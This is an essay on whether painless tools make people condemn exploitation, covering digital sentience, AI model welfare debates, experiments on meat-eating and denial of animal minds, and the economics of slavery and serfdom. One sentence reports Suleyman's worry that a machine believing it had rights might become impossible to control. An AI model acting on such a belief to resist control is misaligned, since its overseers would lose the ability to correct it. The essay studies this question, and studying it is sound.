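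It is hard to know when a part wants anything. Tomasik imagines twenty programs that each write some data to the same place on a disk. Each program overwrites the last one's data, so nineteen of them seem to be frustrated. But if each program only "wants" the disk to hold data of any kind, all twenty are satisfied. The number of frustrated desires depends on how an observer describes the programs, and no fact about the disk seems able to settle it.

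Tomasik even gives a sorting subroutine as an example of a little agent with a goal, which makes it less clear that West's quicksort cannot suffer. He thinks nobody could eliminate suffering at this level without giving up computation altogether, though he is undecided about whether he cares about such suffering. If he were right, practically no computerised tool would be free of suffering, including a modern tractor, which has dozens of subroutines in its engine controller.

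Most people would probably take that as a reason to require more than a goal before calling a thing sentient. The worry is more serious for larger components. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), also by Tomasik, notes that parts resembling agents seem to emerge in many places. A program with thousands of parts that learn, plan and avoid penalties has much more in common with a mouse than quicksort does.

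### Where people want the experience itself

Some uses require a tool that has feelings, because the feelings are part of what the user wants. Baumann divides the possible sources of vast future suffering into incidental, agential and natural ones. Incidental suffering is a side effect of something else that people want. They may be indifferent to it, or dislike it but be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to avoid it. Agential suffering happens because someone wants to cause harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or revenge. Natural suffering, such as that of a wild animal with a parasite, happens without anyone causing it.

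Baumann counts the suffering in experiments as incidental, since researchers want knowledge and not pain. But a researcher who tests a painkiller needs something in pain. A simulated patient might replace the laboratory mouse, which would look like the tractor replacing the ox. But if the simulation were accurate only because it reproduced the pain, the researcher would have replaced one suffering being with another that is much easier to copy. Tomasik imagines scientists running huge numbers of simulated creatures to study evolution, and military planners simulating battles in fine detail.

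The case is less clear for entertainment. An actor can play a dying soldier convincingly without dying, so a game that needs convincing characters may not need sentient ones. A designer trying to save effort would make the game of conscious characters that West's commenter imagined only if simulating a whole person became easier than writing a good imitation. But some players might want the characters' fear to be real, and they would be closer to Baumann's sadists than to people who enjoy a war film.

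The desire for companionship could create demand for sentient machines even if no buyer is cruel. A lonely person may be content with a machine that talks kindly, but someone who wants to be loved wants a companion that can feel love. A manufacturer could try to build one with only pleasant feelings, but buyers might not see a companion that is never hurt or disappointed as a real friend. Adding a little unhappiness might therefore increase sales.

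Tyrants and sadists could also create a demand for sentient machines. Another commenter on West's post pointed out that even lazy people might cause a lot of suffering when they punish digital minds or experiment on them.

Nobody knows how common any of this would be. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses and says that they might cover only a small fraction of the real risks. Tomasik guessed that there was about a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. Still, the examples show that premise 2 is weakest where people want the experience itself. It is strongest for work like ploughing, where the farmer wants only a ploughed field.

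### Proposals to build only tools that cannot suffer

If efficiency will not guarantee tools that cannot feel pain, people could decide to build only those. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like this for very powerful AI in blog posts in December 2008, including *Nonsentient Optimizers* and *Can't Unbirth a Child*. By "sentient" he meant something close to being a person, so he was asking for more than the absence of pain. He reasoned that people can redesign a faulty tool or switch it off, but somebody who creates a person cannot undo it and will owe that person a decent life.

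He also worried that a machine might create people by accident. If it predicted someone's behaviour in enough detail, the prediction might itself be a conscious person, who would die when the calculation ended. As a safeguard he proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that would pass only programs that were definitely not people, even if it also rejected many harmless ones.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson recommended a similar policy for a different reason in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). She used "slaves" to mean servants that people own, and she argued that since people design robots, they should design robots that nobody owes anything. For example, a robot's memory should be backed up elsewhere, so that no one in a burning building would hesitate to save a human being instead of the robot. She was mainly worried that people would give machines the time and care that they should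 give each other.

Metzinger went furthest. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he called for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His 2015 essay had already set out four conditions that he thinks a being must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own.
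- It can have states that represent something as bad for it.
- It experiences these states as simply real, and cannot step back from them.

On Metzinger's view, a machine designed to fail any one of these conditions could not suffer. It might still be conscious and very intelligent.

These proposals change the order in the original argument, where the tools come first and concern for other beings follows. A society that adopted Metzinger's ban for his reasons would already be worried about beings that did not yet exist, and its painless tools would result from that concern. But a society could also follow Bryson and have the same tools without any concern for animals or machines.

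### The lack of an agreed test

The most important objection to all of these proposals is that there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine is sentient. Metzinger wrote in 2015 that people need ways of deciding whether an artificial system is suffering or could suffer. His conditions do not provide one, because someone would still have to find out whether a machine is conscious or has a conscious model of itself. The conditions are also open to dispute, because a newborn baby can almost certainly suffer, but it is far from obvious that it has the kind of self-model Metzinger requires. If he is wrong about that condition, a machine without a self-model could suffer while its makers believed it could not.

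Experts disagree about which theory of consciousness a test should use. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a proposed measure of how well countries have prepared for artificial sentience, describes one team that judged AI systems by six scientific theories of consciousness and found no strong candidates. It also describes an argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Eric Schwitzgebel that some AI systems may already be conscious if one of those theories, global workspace theory, is correct. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) calculates a separate probability of consciousness under each of several rival views, using experts' ratings of the features relevant to each view. The starting probability averages one in six for everything from people to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. For chickens, the model relied on two completed expert surveys. This is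 a reasonable way to organise uncertainty, but it does not establish which view is right.

Asking a machine whether it can suffer does not settle the matter either. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (2026), Caspar Kaiser and Sean Enderby asked several openly available language models more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently answered that people were conscious and that they themselves were not. Kaiser and Enderby then examined the models' internal activity with classifiers, programs trained to detect what a model treats as true, and found no clear evidence that the answers were untruthful. But a truthful answer can still be mistaken, and a model learns what to answer from its training. Being unable to answer is not generally taken as evidence either, since few people conclude that an ox feels nothing because it cannot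 speak.

Yudkowsky's one-sided test is probably the best response, because it asks people to reject any machine that might be able to suffer, instead of judging every case correctly. How much they would give up depends on how many useful machines are in doubt. If most of the best ones are, their owners will have a strong reason to want a less strict test. A mistake could also do far more harm than misjudging a single ox, because a company may run ten million copies of a program it has misjudged.

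### AI systems in 2025 and 2026

AI systems now do skilled work, including running experiments and checking each other's results, and most people do not believe that they are sentient. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which surveyed AI practitioners and the public, about half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI can think or be conscious, now or in future. Among practitioners, only 42% strongly rejected the idea that AI would ever need protections like human rights, while 17% rejected it less strongly and 21% were neutral. According to *The Sentience Readiness Index*, the median estimate among 67 specialists was a 20% chance that someone will create digital minds by 2030. Among 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, the median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%. However, the philosopher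 Thomas Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots, according to Sandle's *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (2026).

The companies disagree too. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, leaves open whether Claude has moral status and calls for caution. When the company retired one model, Opus 3, it interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added rules about abuse of its models. The key phrase, quoted in the headline of Shanklin (2026), *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, covers only extreme cases. The policy exempts ordinary frustration and the testing of models, in a passage that Elgan (2026) quotes with some scorn in *Is AI conscious?*. It therefore resembles a rule against beating an ox for fun more than a decision to stop ploughing with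 oxen. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, objects even to this much. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) says that AI systems feel nothing and must stay that way, because a machine that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He adds that Claude's uncertainty about its own status is not evidence, since Anthropic trained it on a document that expresses the same uncertainty. This is a fair point about Claude's answers, but it doesn't settle whether Claude feels anything.

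Some lawmakers have started to rule out legal personhood for AI before it is known whether AI can suffer. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to both artificial intelligence and nonhuman animals, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a bill that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Such laws are mostly about who can own property, sue or take the blame, and they do not settle whether a machine can suffer. A state can also protect beings it does not recognize as persons, as Idaho and Utah do with their laws against animal cruelty.

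## Whether people condemn a practice once they no longer need it

Premise 3 of the argument is that people come to condemn what they no longer need. The farmer with the tractor might decide that working oxen is wrong because he no longer has any reason to avoid the thought. But he might instead forget about oxen, or join a society for preserving the traditional ox team.

### Pleasants on why people put up with slavery

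The philosopher Nigel Pleasants has come close to defending this premise, using slavery as his example. In 2010 he argued that people had known for a very long time that slavery was dreadful for slaves, but put up with it because they could not conceive of doing without it. On this view, a new awareness of how bad slavery was does not explain its abolition.

*It's Only Natural!* (Blunden, 2025) gives the history behind this thesis. Greek slave-owners admitted that slavery was horrible to endure, and people had argued against it since at least Aristotle's time. Yet in the eighteenth century an estimated 95% of people were still slaves, serfs or otherwise in bondage. Many people believed that free workers would produce only enough to feed themselves, leaving no surplus to support magistrates, priests, teachers or artists, so ending slavery seemed to mean giving up civilisation.

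The spread of wage labour in the eighteenth century undermined this belief, because critics of slavery could now point to free workers who produced plenty. Pleasants thinks moral criticism gains force only when people have an alternative that already exists and would not leave them much worse off. Until then, he writes, objections to the practice remain "merely moralistic expression" (quoted in Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022, *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*).

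*The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (Pleasants, 2018) develops the idea with concepts inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein and Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn, a historian of science, thought scientists usually work within a shared framework, or paradigm, that they rarely question. Pleasants writes similarly of "normal morality" and "moral certainty". For example, people in a slave society might argue about how hard a master may beat a slave while taking it for granted that he may own one.

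The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that nobody can think a custom is unavoidable. Anyone who can say "we keep slaves" can also say "we keep no slaves", and can therefore imagine not keeping them. Pleasants replies that to think slavery avoidable, people must also believe they could live without it and not wreck their society. Blunden agrees, and takes "slavery is necessary" to mean that abandoning it would require too great a sacrifice. He distinguishes this from two other claims, that slavery is impossible to change and that it is natural and therefore good.

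Some of the evidence for the thesis is weaker than it looks. Pleasants points out that few people bothered to justify slavery until late in its history, and he takes this as a sign that they saw no alternative. But Aristotle did justify it, and partly on grounds that had nothing to do with need. The silence of others is also hard to interpret, because people may leave a custom undefended just because its victims cannot make themselves heard.

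Even if Pleasants is right about slavery, his thesis doesn't fully support premise 3. In the earlier formula, *w* is the weight that a society gives the victims and *b* is the practice's advantage over the best alternative. Premise 3 requires *w* to rise because *b* has fallen. Pleasants's slave-owning societies thought *b* was enormous. When wage labour made it look small, a concern that people already had could become effective, even if *w* stayed the same. Blunden says that an alternative is not sufficient, because people must also hold moral beliefs that condemn the practice. That is good support for the enabling version of the claim, but not for premise 3.

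Hopster and colleagues describe two situations. In one, people already think a practice is wrong but find it too hard to give up, and a new technology lets them act on their belief. In the other, self-interest or the lack of an alternative keeps people from seeing the practice as wrong, or from considering the question at all. A new technology might then change what they believe. Only the second situation would support premise 3.

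### How technology changes what people condemn

Hopster and colleagues give contraception as an example of a technology that changed payoffs, meaning how good or bad an action's consequences are in the eyes of the person who performs it. Reliable contraception greatly reduced the risk of pregnancy from sex. In the early 1970s 29% of Americans said that sex before marriage was "not wrong at all", and by the 2010s 55% did. Hopster and colleagues do not credit the whole change to the pill, since women were also taking up paid work and people were becoming more individualistic. Still, it is plausible that moral beliefs changed here because payoffs had, which gives premise 3 some support, although people came to condemn the practice less rather than more. Moral aims also helped to produce the pill. The campaigner Margaret Sanger wanted women to be free to have sex without risking pregnancy, and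 her organisation helped to fund the research.

Technology can also unsettle a norm unintentionally. English gentlemen fought duels with swords until pistols took over in the eighteenth century. Fencing took years of training that few people outside the aristocracy had, whereas a tradesman could buy a pistol and shoot about as well as a lord. Hopster and colleagues suggest that this let the middle classes into duelling, which then stopped being a mark of rank and came to look vulgar and comical. Robert Shoemaker, one of the historians they rely on, doubts this explanation because most duellists in his London records were still gentlemen. If the explanation is right, people came to look down on duelling without much new concern for the men who were shot. Technology may also reinforce norms, as the plough perhaps did with unequal roles for men and women.

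Blunden borrows a simple model from game theory that shows how a better alternative can upset a settled custom. Suppose that people meet in pairs and do well only if both follow the same custom, as when a host and a guest need to agree on what counts as a proper dinner. If both follow the old custom, each gets 1. If both follow the new one, each gets *x*, and if they differ, both get nothing. When a share *p* of the population follows the new custom, someone who joins them can expect *px*, and someone who keeps to the old custom can expect 1 − *p*. The new custom is the better choice when

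*p* > 1 / (1 + *x*).

If the customs are equally good (*x* = 1), the new one needs half the population before it starts to win people over. If it is four times as good, it needs a fifth, and if it is a hundred times as good, it needs only about 1%. A small group of enthusiasts could therefore change what a whole society eats once they had a good enough substitute for meat. But the model includes no payoff for the animal, so a society can switch customs without anybody caring more about the victims. Blunden's version similarly leaves out slaves, because whether free people accepted slavery was affected by its disadvantages for them.

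Technology also affects whether people see the victims. Activists have used hidden cameras, and later smartphones and social media, to show the public what happens in factory farms. But these farms keep animals indoors, so most shoppers see chickens only as meat. Hopster and colleagues call the result "Janus-faced" because both meat production and awareness of animal suffering have increased.

Hopster and colleagues suggest that plant-based or cell-grown meat may become an alternative to factory farming, as Pleasants thinks wage labour was to slavery. Vegetarian food has been available for centuries, but many meat-eaters find its taste or texture unsatisfying. A substitute that satisfied them would make it easier to see animal suffering as something people can end. Hopster and colleagues say that a change in eating habits would then be more likely, though not inevitable.

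### Experiments on eating animals and denying their minds

Psychologists have studied whether using an animal affects what people believe about it. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show moral concern for animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. Eating beef also indirectly led them to attribute to the cow less of the mental capacity it would need to suffer.

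People answered only after eating, so beef may have lowered their concern or nuts may have raised it. The second explanation would support premise 3 much more strongly, because it would mean that a food nobody suffers for made people care more.

Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, ran three further studies on Australian students. In the first, 71 students rated 32 animals for mental capacities such as pain, fear and planning, and the researchers excluded the answers of eight vegetarians. The greater the mental capacities students saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 no relationship) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). These correlations do not show whether people avoid eating animals because they seem clever or decide that animals are stupid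 because they eat them.

In the second study, 66 meat-eating students each saw pictures of a cow and a sheep in a field. A caption said that one animal would move to another paddock and eat grass, and that the other would go to an abattoir. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated the mental capacities of the grazing animal at 4.30 on average and those of the animal going to the abattoir at 4.08.

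The third study came closest to testing a substitute. It began with 128 students, eight of whom withdrew because they did not want to eat meat. The other 120 each rated the mind of a cow or a sheep. Later they wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with a plate of roast meat and a bowl of apples in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat afterwards, and others the apples. Before anyone ate, they rated the other animal.

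| Food the students expected | Average mind rating before | Average mind rating after |
|---|---|---|
| Beef or lamb | 4.31 | 4.03 |
| Apples | 4.40 | 4.38 |

The students who expected meat lowered their ratings of the animal's mind, while those who expected apples barely changed theirs. Chance would not easily explain this difference (*p* = 0.009). The result favours the first explanation for the beef and the nuts, that expecting to eat an animal lowers people's opinion of its mind, and not that expecting to eat something else raises it.

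Bastian and colleagues explain this as a way of escaping the discomfort of liking both animals and meat, as most people do. Their evidence about discomfort is mixed. The students expecting meat did not report a significantly worse mood than the others (*p* = 0.32). But students who had lowered the animal's rating more tended to feel less bad, though the correlation was weak (−0.19). Bastian and colleagues argue that denial had already relieved the discomfort by the time they measured it. That could be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

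*Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat-eaters, using a plan published in advance. The grazing animal's average rating was 4.81 and the doomed animal's was 4.66. The effect size was *d* = 0.30, compared with 0.40 in the original. Here *d* is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.30 means that about 62% of people rated the doomed animal lower and 38% rated it higher. The effect is probably real, but it is small.

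The design is also flawed because everyone rated the grazing animal first and the doomed one second, in both the original and the replication. Some of the drop might come from people giving lower ratings the second time. The apple group in the third study is some evidence against this, because its second ratings were almost the same as its first, but Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat that study. They also mention that Possidónio and colleagues found no link between how edible people thought animals were and how much they thought the animals could think or feel. That team's list included a great many mammals and birds, so the link may depend partly on which animals people rate.

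### Whether concern rises when the need goes

None of the experiments above tests premise 3 directly. The students in the apple group had agreed to eat meat if asked and probably ate some that evening, so they were not a society that had stopped needing it. A direct test would give a random half of several hundred meat-eaters a free substitute that they enjoyed as much as meat. After a year or so, the experimenters would see whether that half had come to think worse of killing cows. They would also ask about mice, which the substitute does not replace, and find out how much people would pay to spare an animal.

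These studies do suggest a limit on how much a substitute could achieve by removing the motive for denial. If eating cows makes people care less about them, those who stop may only come to care as much as they otherwise would have. In the third study, that would be a rise from about 4.0 to about 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Removing the motive can restore suppressed concern, but it can't create concern in someone who never cared about cows, so a society would need another source for any further concern.

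Eating meat for a lifetime may suppress concern for animals more than eating it once does. Bastian and colleagues think that repeated conflict between caring about animals and eating them may permanently change how someone sees those animals, until they no longer feel the conflict. They suggest that butchers and farmers may come to see animals as fairly mindless, and that such views can become part of a culture. If so, a substitute might eventually lead people to feel much more concern, but only after the habit of seeing animals this way had faded. A farmer who has told himself for thirty years that oxen hardly feel the yoke won't necessarily change his mind as soon as he gets a tractor.

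A substitute for meat would also leave some of people's reasons for eating it in place. In 2015 the psychologist Jared Piazza and colleagues asked people to justify eating meat, and found that between 83% and 91% of the answers described it as natural, normal, necessary or nice. A nourishing substitute removes "necessary", and one that tastes as good mostly removes "nice". "Natural" would survive, and might even seem a stronger reason if the substitute were meat grown in a steel tank. "Normal" would survive until most people had switched, after which it would count against meat. This matters for premise 3, because large numbers of people may have to change what they eat before others stop defending meat as normal.

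### Holding a value and acting on it

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown doubts that people's values usually determine what they do. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about British abolitionism, he describes people in the eighteenth century who learned about the slave trade, were horrified by it and did nothing. He thinks it is unusual for people to mobilise around what they think is right. He compares their inaction to eating meat today. People can feed themselves without killing animals, he says, and know that killing them is cruel, but carry on "because that's just what we do".

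Jacobs and colleagues' data fit this well. When they compared people instead of animals, those who credited animals with more mind tended to think eating them was more wrong (a modest correlation of 0.24), but were hardly any less willing to eat them (−0.06). Surveys show the same pattern on a larger scale. In a 2015 American poll that Hopster and colleagues cite, nearly a third of respondents said animals should have the same rights as people, yet far fewer than a third of Americans are vegetarians.

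Brown agrees with Pleasants that ignorance was not what kept slavery going, but they differ on what it takes to get people to act. Pleasants thinks people need a workable alternative, while Brown's example of meat suggests that they can have one and ignore it. Pleasants could reply that a bean stew is not a good enough alternative to a steak. This may be true, but if every failure of moral criticism is taken to show that the alternative was not good enough, no evidence could count against the thesis. To test it fairly, someone would have to measure beforehand how much worse off people think the alternative would make them, and then see whether criticism works better where the expected loss is smaller.

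Blunden adds that people can overestimate what they would lose, because they tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. This bias is weaker in people who have experience of the kind of choice they face, so someone who has eaten a good substitute for a month may be easier to persuade than someone who has only heard about it. People can also underestimate the loss. If campaigners promise that a change will require no sacrifice and it turns out to require a large one, Blunden expects a backlash.

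The gap between belief and action also makes condemnation a poor sign that people have extended their moral concern to animals. The farmer who has replaced his oxen with a tractor gives up nothing by saying that it is wrong to work them, while his neighbour, who has no tractor, would lose his harvest if he acted on that view. If the two men disagree about working oxen, they may still care about the animals equally and differ only in what they would have to give up.

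### Indifference after the animals have gone

When machines replace oxen, people lose a reason to deny that oxen suffer, but they usually stop keeping oxen too. A farmer with a tractor has no reason to breed them, and his grandchildren may never see one. Hopster and colleagues' point about visibility then counts against premise 3. An activist can film inside a shed full of hens and show people what they are paying for. If a substitute empties the shed, the hens stop suffering, but the activist can no longer make the film that might have led people to care about hens.

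The experiments on meat do not show how people treat an animal they neither use nor meet. Bastian and colleagues note that people readily see minds in animals when they want company or need to make sense of what the animal is doing. Both motives are strong in someone who walks behind an ox all day but weak in someone who has only read about ploughing. So a farmer who replaces his ox with a tractor may lose his reason to deny that oxen have feelings, along with most of his chances to notice those feelings.

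Some of these people would probably still condemn ox-ploughing if a pollster asked. But people can look down on an old practice, such as duelling, without any concern for its victims. The farmer's grandchildren may see the ox team, like an outdoor toilet, as something that poor and backward people put up with. They would then have no reason to extend that judgement to the treatment of the mice in the grain store. Even sincere moral condemnation can be narrow. Brown says that nearly all abolitionists expected former slaves to go on working for others, and that opposing slavery did not mean opposing racism.

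### New reasons for keeping an old practice

An alternative can also prompt people to defend the practice more vigorously. Someone who believes that slavery is unavoidable doesn't need to call it good. Blunden argues that once others can see that it is avoidable, those who profit from it need a new justification and have a strong incentive to find one. Explicit moral defences of slavery did become more common as wage labour spread. According to EBSCO (2023), apologists in the American South moved in the early 1830s from merely defending slavery to "aggressively arguing its virtues". They were also answering abolitionists, so the existence of free labour may not have been the main cause.

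This outcome is most likely when most of the losses from a change fall on a few people. A substitute for beef might leave nearly everyone better off but ruin cattle farmers. Blunden's account works best when the people who learn they can do without a practice also have the power to end it. If cattle farmers have enough influence over the law, it may not matter much that shoppers no longer have a reason to defend beef.

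Chimney sweeping in Britain shows that people can defend a practice for decades after a substitute appears. Master sweeps sent small boys up narrow flues, where some of them suffocated. Campaigners objected in the 1770s, and Parliament passed a weak law in 1788, before anyone had a good substitute. In 1803 George Smart invented a jointed brush that could clean most chimneys from below. Campaigners could now answer anyone who asked how else to sweep a chimney, much as Pleasants would expect. Defenders of the old method then said that the brush could not get round the bends in crooked flues, which were common in grand houses, and the House of Lords rejected bills to ban the use of boys. Sweeps kept sending boys up chimneys for about seventy years after Smart's invention. The practice ended only after 1875, when Parliament required sweeps to have a police licence.

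## Slavery: what machines, profits and campaigners each did

If premise 1 is right and people exploit others mainly because it is useful, slavery should spread when slaves are worth more to their owners and shrink when they are worth less. A new tool can raise or lower that value. So it helps to know when forced labor is profitable before asking what ended slavery.

### Why a shortage of workers invites coercion

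Domar (1970), in *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*, revived an old explanation for forced labour, which he had found in the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Suppose that land is free and a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on its own plot. No family will work for a landowner for less than 100 sacks. If his land is no better than theirs, a hired family grows only the 100 sacks he must pay it, and he keeps nothing. He can live off other people's work only if he stops them from leaving. Once settlers have taken all the good land, a family without a plot might get no more than 60 sacks elsewhere. The landowner can then hire it for 60 and keep 40, and he doesn't have to pay for guards.

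Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three. Russia's conquests gave its peasants somewhere to go, and the landlords responded by tying them to the estates. The American North had free land and free farmers, and few people there lived off farm rents. But landlords can tie peasants to estates only with the state's help, and the theory did not explain when the state would help. Domar therefore accepted that free land was neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom.

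The Black Death was an awkward case for him. It killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century, making workers scarce almost everywhere. Over the next few centuries, serfdom declined in most of western Europe but grew harsher in the east. Some historians, notably Robert Brenner, concluded that the shortage of workers explained nothing and the outcome depended on class struggle.

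### The choice between pay and force

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2009), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, built a model in which a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer chooses how much to pay a worker if the work succeeds and how much force to prepare. Force means anything that makes refusing him worse for her, such as armed guards, a magistrate who favours him or confiscated identity papers. If she turns the job down, she gets what she could earn elsewhere, *u*, less the harm *g* he can do her before she escapes. She will therefore accept any terms worth at least *u* − *g* to her.

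Once she has accepted, she chooses how hard to work. Let *a* be the chance that the work then succeeds. The employer pays her only after a success, so he makes the payment in a share *a* of cases. One more unit of force lets him cut that payment by one unit, which saves him *a* on average. Suppose that the extra unit costs him *k* × *g*, where *k* is high if force is expensive or illegal. He keeps adding force until the cost matches the saving:

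*k* × *g* = *a*, so *g* = *a* / *k*.

If *k* is 2, an employer uses 0.2 units of force when he wants a success rate of 0.4, and 0.4 units when he wants a rate of 0.8. The more work he wants from the worker, the more he gains by threatening her.

A shortage of workers has two opposite effects on this choice. When fewer people grow grain, its price rises, so each success is worth more to the employer. He wants more effort and uses more force, as Domar thought. But the shortage also raises wages in the towns, so *u* goes up and the worker becomes more expensive to motivate. The employer settles for less effort and uses less force. (One might expect him to threaten her more when she has somewhere better to go, but in the model he threatens her less.)

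After the Black Death, the second effect may have been stronger in western Europe, where serfs could leave for the towns. Eastern Europe had fewer towns, and western buyers were bidding up the price of its grain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add a third effect that also favours the worker. If an employer has to pay for guards before he knows whether he will find workers, the guards are more likely to go unused when workers are scarce.

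In their model, better tools leave coerced workers worse off, because a more productive employer wants more effort and so uses more force. In one numerical example, raising an employer's productivity from 3.1 to 3.2 lowers the worker's welfare from about 0.99 to 0.97 and slightly lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer.

A law against slavery raises *k*, the cost of using force, while a machine changes how much effort the employer wants. The employer in the model has no conscience, so either change could free the worker without making the employer kinder.

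### A test on Bohemian villages

Klein and Ogilvie (2017), in *Was Domar Right?*, looked for these effects in a 1757 tax register from Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, that recorded how much forced work each village owed its landlord. The register has figures for 11,349 villages, 84% of which owed some. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed 27 days of human labour a week, or about two days per household. Because the whole country had the same laws, Klein and Ogilvie could compare villages without worrying that the state favoured some landlords. They also allowed for differences between estates.

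Villages with more land per household owed more forced labour. In about three quarters of villages, 10% more land per household went with 2% to 3.4% more human labour. The increase stopped only at around 30 hectares per household, where families presumably needed nearly all their time to feed themselves. Being near a town made almost no difference, perhaps because Bohemian towns were too weak to offer serfs much escape.

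Klein and Ogilvie conclude that Domar's effect outweighed the effect of better opportunities elsewhere. But comparing villages is bound to favour Domar's effect because, as they point out, a shortage of workers in one village can hardly raise wages in a town that draws workers from hundreds of villages. So we cannot tell from the register what would have happened if all of Bohemia had run short of workers, as it would after a plague. Serfs also owed this labour partly in return for their land, so families with bigger farms may have owed more of it for that reason.

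Many serfs in the register had to bring a team of oxen or horses to work. When Klein and Ogilvie counted the animals' work too, 10% more land per household went with 5% to 10% more forced work in most villages. They suggest that landlords especially wanted people with teams, who could haul grain to the brewery and ore to the ironworks. As tools, the animals made serfs more worth coercing in these jobs rather than replacing them.

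### Machines that replace slaves and machines that make them more valuable

When a machine can do a coerced worker's job, her effort is worth less to her employer, so he has less reason to force her to work. Economists call such a machine a substitute for her labour. A machine that makes her effort worth more is called a complement, and it gives him more reason to use force. The argument that convenience will end exploitation assumes that tools that cannot suffer are substitutes.

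Even a machine that does the slaves' work can have mixed effects. If it also puts free workers out of a job, coerced workers have worse alternatives to escape to, so *u* falls and force becomes more attractive. Other inventions make force easier. A railway that brings soldiers quickly to a rebellious district lowers *k*, though it feels nothing and does none of the slaves' work.

The best-known complement is the cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794 to pull the seeds out of cotton. According to UCF Pressbooks' *The Economics of Cotton*, a slave could clean about one pound a day by hand and fifty with a gin. In later decades planters expected a good picker to bring in 200 pounds a day, of which roughly two thirds was seed. Cleaning that much would have taken more than two months by hand, but it took less than a day and a half with a gin.

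For cleaning cotton alone, the gin was the sort of machine West had in mind, since it took over dull and painful work and felt nothing. But no machine could pick cotton. Once cleaning was cheap, planters needed more field workers, and they used more slaves to do the work.

| | Around 1790 to 1800 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people in the United States | 700,000 | 3.95 million |
| Cotton grown in a year | very little | over 2 billion pounds |
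| Price of a strong young field hand in New Orleans | about $500 | about $1,800 |

The price of a slave more than tripled while the number of slaves rose more than fivefold and most other prices in America were falling. A larger supply normally lowers the price, so demand for slaves must have grown even faster than their number. The growth in numbers does not prove much by itself, because most of it came from births, and the free population grew even faster, with the help of immigration.

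The gin was not the only cause. English mills wanted the cotton, and the United States was taking huge areas of good cotton land from Native American nations, which created the combination of empty land and scarce workers that Domar described. But planters could not have sold so much cotton if slaves had been cleaning it by hand. *The Disaster of Innovation* says the gin may have made the working day easier for a few slaves but concludes, probably rightly, that it greatly increased the misery of slaves as a whole.

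Virginia and Maryland offer even stronger evidence, because many owners there did need fewer slaves. When the price of tobacco fell, they turned to wheat, which took much less labour. Some freed the slaves they no longer needed. Far more sold them, according to UCF Pressbooks, as a farmer might sell his oxen after buying a tractor. Between 1790 and 1859 Virginians sold more than half a million people, many of whom ended up on cotton plantations further south. Slaves who are useless to one owner can still be valuable to another, so a substitute for their labour frees few people until it has spread to most of the jobs that slaves could do.

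Machines picked less than a tenth of the American cotton crop in 1950 and nearly all of it by about 1970. If planters had kept slavery until they had a good mechanical substitute for pickers, it would have lasted about eighty years past the Civil War.

### Whether slavery was already failing when Britain attacked it

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833. If slavery was losing money by then, its end could be a case of replacement, with moral arguments as the public justification rather than the cause. The historian Eric Williams argued something like this in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He thought profits from slavery helped pay for Britain's industry, and industrialists then turned against slavery when the West Indian colonies declined and free trade suited them better.

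Seymour Drescher made the strongest reply in *Econocide* (1977), showing that the West Indies had a larger share of Britain's overseas trade in the years before 1807 than before the American Revolution. British slave traders were busy, and Britain had just acquired colonies such as Trinidad with plenty of land not yet planted with sugar. His title means that Britain killed a healthy business. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about declining profits, but that Williams's argument about free trade has lasted better.

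Brown takes much the same view of the profits. He told 80,000 Hours that many economic historians think British slavery would have thrived through the nineteenth century if the slave trade had continued. He allowed for exceptions such as Barbados, where slavery had become less profitable, especially after 1807. But he could not think of any slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid.

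This evidence is strong, but it has a gap. An owner whose slaves earn him less will usually sell them rather than free them, as long as someone will buy them. A business can also decline for decades without anyone announcing its end. Owners who expect abolition have reason to insist that their slaves are valuable, because it raises the compensation they can ask for. In 1833 Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending.

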